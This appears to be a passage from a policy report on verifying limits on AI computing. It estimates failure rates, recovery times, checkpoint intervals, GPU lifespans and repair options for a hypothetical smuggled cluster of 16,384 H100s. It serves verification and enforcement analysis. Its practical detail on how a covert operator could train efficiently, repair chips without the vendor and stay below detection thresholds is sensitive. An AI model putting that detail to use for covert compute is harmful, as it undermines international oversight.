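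An inspector can learn very little from these methods when a site draws only a few tens of kilowatts. Two servers with 16 H100s between them, the treaty's limit for unmonitored chips, need about 25 kW with cooling, no more than a busy restaurant kitchen. Spread over the same hectare, their heat comes to 2.5 watts per square metre, too little to distinguish from the normal variation between roofs. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse energy data may reveal only large violations and call for more precise methods to find smaller ones.

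The published assessments are expert judgements, not results of field trials. Wasil and colleagues relied on a literature review and informal interviews, and call their work an initial step. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also considers large-scale computing detectable because it takes so much equipment. For known sites, it suggests tamper-detecting power meters, which could record each chip's energy use over time but not what the chip was computing. Experts disagree widely about whether rival states could rely on verification built into hardware. The most optimistic expect it could be produced at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

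## Measure how often runs stop, and how much time that costs

Even a site with enough power and a fast network can't train without interruptions. Because the GPUs wait for each other, one broken chip, cable or program normally stops the whole run. The operator then has to find the fault, swap in a healthy server, reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. How often runs stop depends mainly on the number of servers, and how long each recovery takes depends mainly on the operator's skill and spare machines.

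### How often large runs stop

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 is the natural baseline, because it used the same number and type of chips as the running example. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours, or one per 50,700 GPU-hours. Lao and colleagues give 2.7 hours for the same run, which is roughly the average if all 466 interruptions are counted.

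Counting stops per 1,000 servers per day makes clusters of different sizes easier to compare. The Llama run had a rate of 3.8. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. At the lower rate, the running example would stop once every 5.1 hours.

The failure rate can vary a lot even within one company. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters, one with 16,000 A100s and the other with 8,000. Both ran a mixture of jobs, most of them small. For jobs on more than 128 GPUs, the larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day and the smaller one had 2.34. The two clusters share a design, and the researchers suspect that the larger one's workloads put more strain on its GPUs. The larger cluster's rate also moved between about 2.5 and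 17.5 during the year. A driver bug raised it for a while, and a few servers with bad InfiniBand links later raised it again. At a rate of 17.5, the running example would stop every 40 minutes.

Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 63 B200 servers, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8, so this result doesn't show that B200s fail more often than H100s. The training software logged 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 hours (about 54 days), more than the number of failures because runs can also crash when no hardware has failed.

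The highest failure rates come from Alibaba's commercial cloud. *Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports one to seven failures a week there for a typical group of 128 GPUs. The count probably includes faults in customers' own software, so it is a better guide to what an average user experiences than to how often the hardware breaks.

| Cluster | GPUs | Stops per 1,000 servers a day | Same rate on 2,048 servers |
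|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.3 | One every 5.1 hours |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | 8,000 A100s | 2.3 | One every 5.0 hours |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 3.8 | One every 3.1 hours |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | 4.9 | One every 2.4 hours |
| Meta, larger research cluster | 16,000 A100s | 6.5 | One every 1.8 hours |
| Alibaba's cloud | Groups of 128 | 9 to 63 | One every 11 minutes to 1.3 hours |

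These organisations count failures differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. In the running example, a competent operator can reasonably expect one stop every two to five hours, and a newcomer should expect more frequent stops in the first months.

Doubling the number of servers halves the time between stops. At the Llama rate, 32 servers (256 GPUs) would stop about once every eight days, and two servers (16 GPUs) about once every four months. Kokolis's team confirmed this pattern for jobs of up to 4,096 GPUs, but their published figure of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs, which Lao's team repeats, doesn't fit it. The larger cluster's failure rate implies about 29 hours at 1,024 GPUs and about seven hours at 4,096.

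### What stops a run

Hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected stops in both of Meta's large runs, but the mix of faults differed between them. The next table shows Meta's counts for the main causes as daily stops per 1,000 servers.

| Cause | Llama 3.1 405B | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, apart from its memory | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| HBM | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Software bug | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Network switch or cable | 0.32 | 0.12 |
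| Unplanned server maintenance | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Communication timeout, cause unclear | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Silent data corruption | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Solid-state drive | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Device on the PCIe connection | Not listed | 0.41 |

HBM became the largest single cause of stops in the later job, at 22.9%, even though HBM faults per server fell by about a fifth. This happened because other GPU faults fell by almost nine tenths, although some of those may now appear under PCIe devices. Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement to Meta's engineers, who fixed specific kinds of failure and quickly removed any GPU that malfunctioned.

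An owner of smuggled chips could copy the second measure only by giving up capacity, because they would have to pull each suspect server from the job and replace it with another. So the Llama rate of one stop every 3.1 hours is a fairer assumption for the running example than Meta's later, lower rate.

GPUs are the weakest part of a server in all these records. By Meta's counts, GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419 Llama stops, or 64%, although its published percentage is 58.7%. Processors, power supplies and main memory each caused less than 1%. In Lablup's smaller sample, NVLink errors were the most common identified fault, accounting for five of 17.

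### Meta's two figures for 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs, but this figure should be treated with caution. They call it an estimate in their introduction and production data later on. It equals 80 failures a day across 12,500 servers, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers a day, nearly three times the rate they measured on 32,000 GPUs. At 2.3 stops per 1,000 servers a day, the job should stop 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes.

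The 18-minute figure may come from Meta's larger research cluster, whose failure rate of 6.50 works out to one failure every 17.7 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If so, it describes older A100s with mixed workloads, but Salpekar and colleagues don't say this is the source. Alternatively, a job that spans several buildings might fail more often per server because it depends on more network equipment than a smaller job. Lablup cites a third estimate, by a different group, of one failure roughly every 30 minutes.

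An analyst might scale the 18-minute figure to the running example's 2,048 servers and get one stop every 1.8 hours. That is possible, but more pessimistic than the results of either of Meta's large training runs.

### How often to save

A stopped run loses the work done since its last checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces that loss, but each save can pause training. Engineers balance lost work against pauses with the Young-Daly rule, which follows from a short calculation.

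Suppose a save pauses training for a time δ, the operator saves at intervals of T, and the run fails on average once in a time M. The pauses take up a share δ/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work, which is a share T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × δ × M)

Lablup calculated that the best interval between saves on its own cluster was 45 minutes, given that a save took about 18 seconds and the run failed every 56.2 hours. The operators saved every 133.5 minutes, which lost 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%. The difference is small because failures were rare. Runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 59 minutes of work, close to half the interval, as the rule assumes.

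Saving every 133.5 minutes would waste more time on the running example's 2,048 servers, because failures would come much more often. With a stop every 3.1 hours, the cluster would lose about a third of its time to repeating work done since the last save. The best interval between saves depends on how long each save pauses the GPUs.

| Pause per save | Best interval | Time lost to pauses and repeated work |
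|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4% |
| 30 seconds | 14 minutes | 7% |
| 5 minutes | 43 minutes | About 23% |

Meta's storage would need half a minute to write a full checkpoint for the Llama cluster. Training can resume before the write finishes, because the GPUs can copy their state into the servers' main memory and continue while the CPUs send it to storage. An owner with slow storage can use this method too, as long as each save finishes before the next one starts.

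Kokolis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a job on 12,000 A100s in their less reliable cluster. To spend 90% of the time on useful training, the operator would have to cut the pause to about ten seconds, or reduce failures from 6.5 per 1,000 servers a day to about one.

### Recovery speed decides the outcome

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress. If a cluster trains for M hours between stops and then needs R hours to recover, the share is M/(M + R), not counting time lost to saves and repeated work. The table applies this formula to the running example at three failure rates.

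| Time to recover | Stop every 5.1 hours | Stop every 3.1 hours | Stop every 1.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 minutes (Lao and colleagues, 8,192 GPUs) | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| 10 minutes (Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs) | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 68 minutes (He and colleagues, 256 GPUs) | 82% | 73% | 61% |
| 1.9 hours (Lablup, automatic) | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| 3.3 hours (Lablup, manual) | 61% | 48% | 35% |

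Recovery time, which varies down each column, changes the result much more than the time between stops does in the top rows, where recovery is fast. If recovery takes ten minutes, the cluster completes nearly as much training when it stops every two hours as when it stops every five. With a stop every 3.1 hours, ten-minute recovery leaves 95% of the two-year ceiling, or 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Recovery in 3.3 hours leaves 48%, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still five times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

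Meta's results show that fast recovery is possible at this size. Effective training time was over 90% for Llama 3.1 405B and between 95 and 97% for the later job. With 466 stops in 54 days, over 90% means that each stop took away less than 17 minutes of training on average, including repeated work. Automation handled nearly all the stops, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

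The 6.5 minutes come from a production job at a large cloud provider. According to Lao and colleagues, stopping the failed job took half a minute and assigning healthy servers took 1.5 minutes. Loading the checkpoint, reconnecting the GPUs and warming up the software took the other 4.5 minutes. The 6.5 minutes doesn't include the time taken to find the fault.

Finding the fault can take longer than the rest of the recovery. He et al. describe a recovery on 256 H800s at Alibaba in which the job hung for up to 30 minutes before the communication software timed out. Resubmitting the job then took nine minutes, setting up the software took 14, and repeating lost work took 15. This was the procedure for transient faults, which made up 73% of errors and could be fixed by a restart. When engineers had to find and remove a broken server by hand, the job could stay stopped or run at reduced capacity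 for hours or days.

Lablup's median of 3.3 hours comes from 17 manual recoveries. The longest took 53 hours, partly because some failures happened at night or at weekends. Total lost time depends on the mean recovery time, which such long outages pull above the median, so 48% may be optimistic for a team that recovers manually. The median of 1.9 hours for automatic recovery comes from only four cases. Automation also failed in eight of the 12 series of restarts in which operators relied on it, mostly because the software or network problem was still there. One job failed 30 times in a row.

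Even so, Lablup lost little time to slow recovery. Its job ran on 60 servers and failed only once every 56 hours, so with a delay of 3.3 hours it lost about 6% of its time. Large training sessions occupied almost 97% of the period. A team that has run only a cluster of this size might believe its procedures work well, then lose half its time on a cluster 34 times as large.

Fast recovery requires spare servers as well as good software. Lao and colleagues point out that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000, so replacements were always available. Alibaba keeps 6% of its GPUs in reserve. The owner in the running example has only 16,384 GPUs, so a 6% reserve would take 123 servers out of the job. That is worthwhile if it cuts recovery from hours to minutes.

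But spares have to be ready for use. Lablup's operators had three spare servers, but single-server jobs often occupied them. Once, technicians replaced failed hardware but nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the new servers couldn't join the cluster and the job failed to restart for hours. An owner who can't call the supplier needs software that doesn't depend on such licences.

An inspector who can see a few weeks of a cluster's job logs and checkpoint files can estimate both the time between stops and the time to recover. The logs show when each session started and ended, and the checkpoint files carry the time of each save.

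### Training on while part of the cluster restarts

Meta developed a way to avoid stopping every GPU when one fails. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by splitting 98,304 H100s in four buildings into 12 groups of 8,192. Each group held a complete copy of the model and trained on its own share of the text. If a GPU failed, only its group restarted, and the other 11 kept training.

Ordinary communication software makes this difficult because it fixes the list of participating GPUs at the start and needs a full restart to change it. Restarting also takes longer on a larger cluster. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, and reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. Meta therefore wrote a separate program for exchanging gradients between groups. The servers' CPUs track which groups are working and add or remove them, while the GPUs move the data at nearly full speed.

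A group that returns also has to catch up, because the others have kept updating the model. It copies the latest state from a healthy group while that group computes the next step. At the end of the step, the returning group contributes a gradient of zero and receives the other groups' gradients, so it ends up with the same weights as they have.

Salpekar and colleagues say that this raises effective training time from 44 to 80% at 100,000 GPUs. The old method loses 10 of every 18 minutes, which leaves 8/18, or 44%. With the new one, all groups wait for three minutes and 11 of the 12 work during the other seven:

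(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

This comparison depends on the 18-minute figure. With a failure every 50 minutes, the rate from Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, the same calculation gives an increase from 80% to 93%. The comparison also counts recovery as part of the 18 minutes. If the job instead trained for 18 minutes between stops, the old method would achieve 64%. But the comparison leaves out the work that the old method repeats after each restart, which makes that method look better than it is.

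The three-minute wait is partly a projection. In the full-scale test, the groups waited about three minutes after the failure and another 100 seconds when the failed group returned. A software bug and a program that smooths power demand caused 90 seconds of the first delay. The researchers found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured delays, effective training time would be about 72%.

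They ran only one short experiment at full scale. To check whether missing groups harm the model, they trained smaller models on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removed up to three groups at a time. The results fluctuated for a while but ended up the same as without failures. This is encouraging, although a model with trillions of parameters might behave differently.

In the running example, the method would help a slow operator most. A team that already recovers in ten minutes has only 5% to gain. But if repairs take 3.3 hours and the owner divides the 2,048 servers into 16 groups of 128, a failure every 3.1 hours would keep about one group out of action at any time, a loss of 7%. Three-minute waits would take away about another 2%. Effective training time would then be about 91% instead of 48%, without any faster repairs.

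Software that keeps training going through failures is hard to build. Research by He and colleagues found that earlier systems of this kind trained at a fraction of the speed of Megatron, Nvidia's widely used training software, when nothing was broken. Lao's team, which includes engineers at Alibaba, prepares a standby server in the background and, in a test on 1,024 GPUs, used it to replace a failed server within about 20 seconds. The large Chinese cloud providers are therefore already working on this problem, but a less experienced buyer would probably have to rely on ordinary restarts.

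### Slow servers and repeat offenders

Some faults slow a run without stopping it. A GPU that overheats or a cable that drops data may keep working, but every other GPU has to wait for it. If one server in the running example ran 10% slower than the rest, the cluster would lose nearly as much output as if 200 servers were missing.

Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which slow components affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed those jobs by an average of 35%. A second study it cites found slow workers in 42.5% of jobs, but estimated that they wasted only about 10% of GPU time. The main cause in that study was uneven division of work, which better software can correct, so a slow cluster doesn't necessarily have bad hardware.

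Problems do tend to recur on the same few servers. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days. Exclusion doesn't prove a defect, since the operators sometimes acted on suspicion, and a 60-server job always leaves three machines out. But the operators deliberately set aside two of the three for nearly all of the 73 days, and the third for more than two thirds of them. They had no tool to measure each server's speed during training, so they noticed slow machines only by comparing sessions.

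Kokolis and colleagues call such machines lemons and built a system to find them. Because a single failure could be bad luck, the system combines records such as error codes, repair tickets and the number of jobs that failed on each server. They used 28 days of data to set the thresholds and identified 40 faulty servers in the two research clusters, with more than 85% accuracy. The 24 in the larger cluster were only 1.2% of its servers. The causes included GPUs (28%), main memory modules (21%) and PCIe connections (15%). Jobs on 512 or more GPUs failed 14% of the time before Meta dealt with the lemons and 4% of the time afterwards.

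Failures are hard to diagnose because the part that reports an error is often healthy. When one GPU stops responding, the others time out while they wait for it, and the logs fill with what look like network errors. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that collects records from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and works backwards to find the GPU that the others are waiting for. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures on jobs with hundreds of GPUs, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest.

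Meta also had help from Nvidia's engineers, whom Kokolis and colleagues thank for finding the causes of failures and slow network links and for helping to develop new checks. A smuggler's customer would have to do this work alone or hire people who had done it elsewhere. The basic method is to swap servers in and out until the problem moves. This needs no special tools, but it could take days on 2,048 servers.

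### Silent data corruption

The hardest faults to find are wrong results that trigger no error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. A GPU with a tiny manufacturing defect, or one worn by age, might miscalculate only at certain temperatures or with certain numbers. The run continues, and the errors feed into the model's weights.

Meta attributed six of the 419 Llama stops to silent corruption. In the later job, corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 stops, or 5.5%, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

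Meta now also has a test for suspect machines. Engineers remove every source of randomness from a small training job, run it on several servers and compare the results, which should match exactly. The test requires skill but no help from Nvidia, so the owner of a smuggled cluster could use it too. Each server has to leave the main job during the test.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied how much harm an undetected fault would do in *LLM-PRISM*. They used Nvidia's own circuit design for the H100 to simulate how permanent defects alter the chip's results, then introduced the same errors into 7,664 training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 or 355 million parameters. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which was treated as defective.

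Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76% of the runs produced a model that predicted text as well as one trained without the fault. For the smaller model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large training runs, 27% crashed, which wastes time but alerts the operator, and 6% finished with measurably worse predictions. In 8-bit arithmetic, 42% crashed and fewer than 1% finished with worse predictions.

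In the more troubling runs, an operator who watched only the error on the training text would have missed the damage. That error stayed close to normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy run, and the finished models scored lower on two language tests.

These percentages don't apply directly to the running example. The models were tiny, and the defective GPU did 1/16 of the work, compared with 1/16,384 in the running example. In a large cluster, averaging gradients over many groups should dilute some of the errors. Tyagi and colleagues also chose how often each fault appeared and included only faults that the chip's built-in checks miss, so they measured the effect of such defects, not how common they are. Kokolis and colleagues say that users of Meta's research clusters rarely complained about silent corruption.

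The practical defence is to keep old checkpoints. If the owner saves every 14 minutes and keeps only the latest ten, those checkpoints reach back a little over two hours, which is too short for a fault that takes days to find. Also keeping one checkpoint from each of the past ten days would let the owner go back to before the corruption began. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, these would need another 49 TB, which is little storage for something that could save weeks of training.

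## Estimate how many failed parts are lost for good without the vendor

Interruptions delay the owner's work, and a cluster without a supply of new parts also shrinks as GPUs fail. The owner in the running example has no warranty, no supplier and no spare GPUs. What matters over two years is therefore how many GPUs are lost permanently, meaning that neither a reset nor a repair returns them to service. No large operator appears to have published that number for the H100, so an assessor has to estimate it from records that mostly measure other things.

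### An interruption is not a dead chip

Some hardware faults stop a training run but leave the GPU usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting jobs quickly, separates failures after which training can resume on the same GPUs from failures that require a reset, repair or replacement. For example, an uncorrectable error in HBM can end the program that was using the faulty memory, but the GPU can then run a new one. At Alibaba, a restart was enough for 73% of the errors that He and colleagues studied.

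Many of the remaining faults need only a restart or reset. Nvidia's driver reports each kind of GPU fault with a numbered code, and Lablup sorted the codes from its B200 cluster by remedy. The operator restarts the program after a contained memory error, resets the GPU after an NVLink error, and reboots the whole server after a GPU drops off its PCIe connection. The GPU may need replacing only if the fault keeps coming back.

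*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 A100 and A40 GPUs logged 63,253 errors. Four GPUs produced more than 60% of these, and nearly all of that share came from one GPU. Only six GPUs had memory errors that error correction couldn't fix, and four ran out of spare memory to replace faulty sections. The two groups may overlap. The researchers think Delta's staff probably replaced these GPUs, so more than 63,000 errors may have led to about ten replacements.

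Repeated faults inflate failure counts on other systems too. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with a GPU three times between March 2025 and January 2026. A log of interruptions would list three failures, but one bad connector may have caused them all. Failures also often have causes other than hardware. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, software problems made up 46% of the maintenance tickets for a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, hardware 41%, and the building or its environment 13%, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026).

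### Where 9% and 3% a year come from

The most quoted failure rate for the H100 is 9% a year. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, in which Meta attributed 148 unexpected stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to HBM. Scaling 54 days up to a year gives

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365/54 = 9.1%

Shilov published this 9% figure in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* on Tom's Hardware and multiplied it by three to get about 27% after three years. If 9% of the surviving GPUs fail each year, the result is closer to 25%, but that difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the 9%.

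Meta counted the events that stopped its run, not the GPUs it discarded. A reset probably resolved some of the 220 stops, and some GPUs probably failed more than once. But the calculation leaves out 48 stops that Meta blamed on other GPU faults, such as overheating or errors in the chip's small internal memory. Including them raises the figure from 9% to 11%. The calculation also leaves out any GPU that died in an idle server or during a test. So 9% isn't a strict upper limit on permanent loss, but the true figure is probably well below it.

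The same calculation for Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs gives a much lower rate. Salpekar and colleagues don't state how long the job ran, but their other numbers imply it. They list 678 stops and give a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day. With 4,000 servers, that is 9.2 stops a day, so the data cover about 74 days. Meta blamed 155 stops on HBM and 50 on the GPU's computing parts:

(155 + 50) / 32,000 × 365/74 = 3.2%

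Another 122 stops involved devices connected by PCIe, some of them GPUs and others solid-state drives. Including all of them would raise the rate to 5%.

The drop from 9% to 3% doesn't necessarily mean that fewer GPUs died, because Meta also removed faulty GPUs more quickly, before they could stop the run again.

The two jobs' rates are much closer for HBM alone. The 72 HBM stops in the Llama run correspond to 3.0% of GPUs a year, and the 155 in the later job to 2.4%. The HBM rate matters because HBM is among the hardest parts to repair. Both figures include errors that a restart or reset cleared, so the share of GPUs whose memory failed permanently is lower.

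### What longer records show

IBM has published one of the few records that cover more than a few months. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes Vela, a cluster of A100 servers with eight GPUs each. Over two years, an average of about 2% of the servers crashed each month, and 5% in the worst case. Later papers sometimes repeat these figures loosely. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper, cites 2 to 5% of servers a month, which turns an average and a peak into a range.

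IBM's 2% a month is the share of servers that crashed. If each crash involved one faulty GPU out of eight, that would equal 3% of GPUs a year, not a quarter of them. The GPU failure rate could be lower, because some crashes came from main memory, or higher, because the 2% leaves out GPU failures that slowed a job without crashing the server.

The main cause of the crashes was the baseboard that holds the eight GPUs, followed by the NVLink system. IBM had to take the crashed servers out of the cluster, and the vendor repaired or replaced most of them. At IBM's average rate, 41 servers a month would crash in the running example. A broken baseboard idles eight GPUs even if they all still work, so the owner could run short of working baseboards before working GPUs.

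The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that operated from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of 19,319 Titan GPUs, reports that the first serious failure was an uncorrectable memory error in 3,093 of them and a lost connection in 1,127. Together these are 22% of the GPUs in nearly seven years, or 3 to 4% a year if the failures had come evenly. According to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), both kinds of failure were typical signs of failing resistors on the GPU's circuit board and often led to a replacement.

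Titan's GPUs failed more often in warmer positions. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, a blog post by Goedecke, a software engineer, reproduces survival curves from an earlier study. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and more than 95% of the GPUs in the lowest section survived for three years. After six years, survival in that section ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest. GPUs higher in the cabinet had lower survival rates. An owner with poor cooling should therefore expect higher losses, especially from chips that were already old when they arrived.

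Some smaller records count faulty or replaced GPUs directly. Lablup describes one replacement among 504 B200s in 55 days, which scales to 1.3% a year. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) covers a year of running a language model on 128 second-hand V100s, the Nvidia generation before the A100. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart or reboot. The paper calculates a failure rate of 6.25% a year by dividing eight broken parts by 128 GPUs. But five of those parts were CPUs, two were network cards and only one was a GPU, so the rate for GPUs was 0.8%. The owners had tested and sorted the cards before using them, which would have removed the weakest.

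| Record | What it counts | Share of GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 H100s | Stops blamed on a GPU or its HBM | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | Stops blamed on a GPU or its HBM | 3%, or 5% with all PCIe devices |
| Titan, nearly seven years | First serious failure of each GPU | 3 to 4% on average |
| IBM, A100 servers, two years | Server crashes | 3% if each involves one GPU |
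| Lablup, 504 B200s | GPUs replaced | 1.3% (one GPU) |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 V100s | GPUs replaced | 0.8% (one GPU) |
| Cui and colleagues, 848 A100s and A40s | GPUs with uncorrectable memory errors | 0.3% |

The lowest rates are poor estimates for the H100. Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, and a rate based on a single replacement could easily be several times too high or too low. *Leto* also cites a finding that H100s with 96 GB of memory have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 GB. The extra memory explains most, but not all, of that difference.

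For the running example, 3% a year is a reasonable central assumption for losses, with 1% as the low case and 9% as the high case. The stockpile would lose about 14 GPUs a month at 1%, 41 at 3% and 123 at 9%. Losses may be higher in the first months. On Delta, most of the serious memory faults appeared while staff were still testing the machine, and smuggled servers may also have been damaged in transport. An inspector who sees many early failures shouldn't assume the rate will continue.

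### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

A much more pessimistic figure has circulated since 2024. Shilov reported that an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, said a GPU lasts one to two years under typical AI workloads, or three at most. If this were true, smuggled chips would wear out fast enough to solve most of the smuggling problem. Shilov warned that he couldn't verify the architect's identity, but he thought the claim had merit because modern GPUs run so hot.

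Goedecke traced the quote to a screenshot posted by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. The architect's wording was tentative: "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Similar screenshots from the account came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. Goedecke suspects this one did too, and points out that such experts have an incentive to sound confident. He also doubts that someone who knew Google's failure rate would have offered a guess.

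Other writers then presented the guess as established. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post for Princeton University's technology policy centre, Kshirsagar wrote that technical analyses had "converged" on one to three years, but his only evidence of physical failure came from the same unnamed architect. He also argued that better chips make old ones uneconomic. That may be true for a cloud company, but it doesn't apply to an owner who can't buy better chips during a pause.

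Meta's figures are also evidence against the claim. If GPUs lasted two years on average and failed at a steady rate, about 1,200 of Meta's 16,384 would have failed permanently during the 54-day Llama run. Almost every such failure would have stopped the run, yet Meta recorded only 419 unexpected stops from all causes. These GPUs may have been fairly new, and a 54-day record can't rule out a steep rise in failures with age. But Titan's survival curves and IBM's two years of data show no collapse in GPU survival by the third year.

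More recent evidence points the same way, though much of it is anecdotal. Goedecke mentions Google's claim that some of its own AI chips were still running at full utilisation after eight years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so some of those servers could be nearly six years old. But Amazon can get replacement GPUs from Nvidia, so the servers may not still have their original ones. Goedecke also found no sign that the operators of Summit, Titan's successor, replaced its more than 27,000 V100s between 2018 and 2024. That makes a three-year limit unlikely but doesn't show how many failed.

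People who repair GPUs in China give a less reassuring estimate. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report from July 2025, cites industry sources who said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If this is an average, 20 to 50% of GPUs would need repair each year, or 270 to 680 a month in the running example. The sources had a business interest in repairs and saw mainly broken chips, but some of the GPUs they described had run around the clock for years, perhaps with worse cooling and maintenance than Meta's. Their estimate is a useful warning about repair needs, but it isn't a rate of permanent loss.

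### What technicians can repair

Whether a fault is permanent depends on the part.

| Failed part | Usual remedy | Prospects without Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| HBM stack or GPU processor | Replace the whole GPU module | Almost certainly lost |
| Circuit board of the GPU module | Solder on new components | Often repairable |
| Baseboard with NVLink switches | Vendor repairs or replaces it | Difficult without a spare board |
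| CPU or memory module | Replace it | Available, but expensive in 2026 |
| Fan | Replace it | Easy |
| Power supply | Replace it with a matching model | Usually easy |
| Network card | Replace it | Possible, but fast cards are hard to find |
| Transceiver or cable | Clean or replace it | Easy |

A GPU automatically corrects small errors in its HBM and can replace a faulty row of memory cells with a spare one, for up to 512 rows on an A100. Cui and colleagues found that spare rows and other safeguards kept the GPU working after about 70% of uncorrectable errors. According to Lablup, Nvidia's rules call for a new GPU after eight uncorrectable faults in one section of memory. An owner without a warranty could ignore that rule and move the GPU to smaller jobs, where each crash wastes less computing time.

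If a stack of HBM fails completely, the owner almost certainly loses the GPU. Replacing the stack would mean removing it without damaging its neighbours and bonding a new one across thousands of microscopic connections, which takes the equipment of a chip-packaging factory. There is no public evidence that any repair shop does this with an H100.

A fault elsewhere on the GPU's module may be cheap to fix. The module's circuit board also carries voltage regulators, resistors and connectors, which a skilled technician can replace under a microscope. Titan's operators lost many GPUs to bad resistors, which are among the cheapest parts on a board. An operator who couldn't get new GPUs would have had good reason to try replacing the resistors.

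The baseboard is harder to repair because it is much larger and carries Nvidia's own switch chips. The owner could move working GPUs from a broken board to another of the same type, but each move risks damaging the connectors.

A failed fan or power supply rarely destroys a GPU, but neglecting it can slow the whole cluster. On Vela, a power fault triggered a safeguard in one server that cut the power limit for each of its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150. All 768 GPUs in the job then ran at about a third of normal speed until engineers found the faulty server among the 96. Replacing a power supply takes minutes if the owner has the right model, so it would be sensible to buy a few shelves of spare fans and power supplies before a pause.

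Network parts fail too rarely to limit the cluster's life. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's experience that each month 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail and 0.051% of those switches crash or have a critical error. With 16,384 such links and 512 switches, the running example would have about nine failed links a month, often because of a single transceiver or cable, and one switch failure every four months.

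Repair therefore helps least with the parts that probably matter most. If every HBM fault in Meta's data were permanent and technicians could fix everything else, they would save two thirds of the faulty GPUs with the Llama run's mix of faults but only a quarter with the later job's. No repairer has published a success rate that would show which fraction is more realistic.

### Whether repair shops could keep up

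China already has an industry that repairs restricted GPUs. According to BNN Bloomberg, about a dozen small firms offered this service in July 2025, mostly for H100s and A100s. One firm in Shenzhen had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and testing them in a room that could hold 256 servers. Another firm, which used to rent out GPUs, could repair up to 200 a month. Their services included testing software, repairing fans, finding faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

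Even at a failure rate of 9% a year, the running example would have 123 faulty GPUs a month, about a quarter of what the larger firm said it could handle. That firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, so the owner would pay $2 to $4 million a year to maintain hardware worth about $510 million. But "up to 500" is the firm's own figure, and it doesn't show how many GPUs worked after repair or how long they lasted.

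Demand from the rest of China could also fill the shops. If 9% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate failed each year, about 3,500 would need repair each month. A dozen firms with the average capacity of these two could repair 4,200 a month, but they also serve people who bought A100s before the United States banned their sale to China in 2022, so they may have little capacity left. If the failure rate were 3% a year, they would have plenty of spare capacity.

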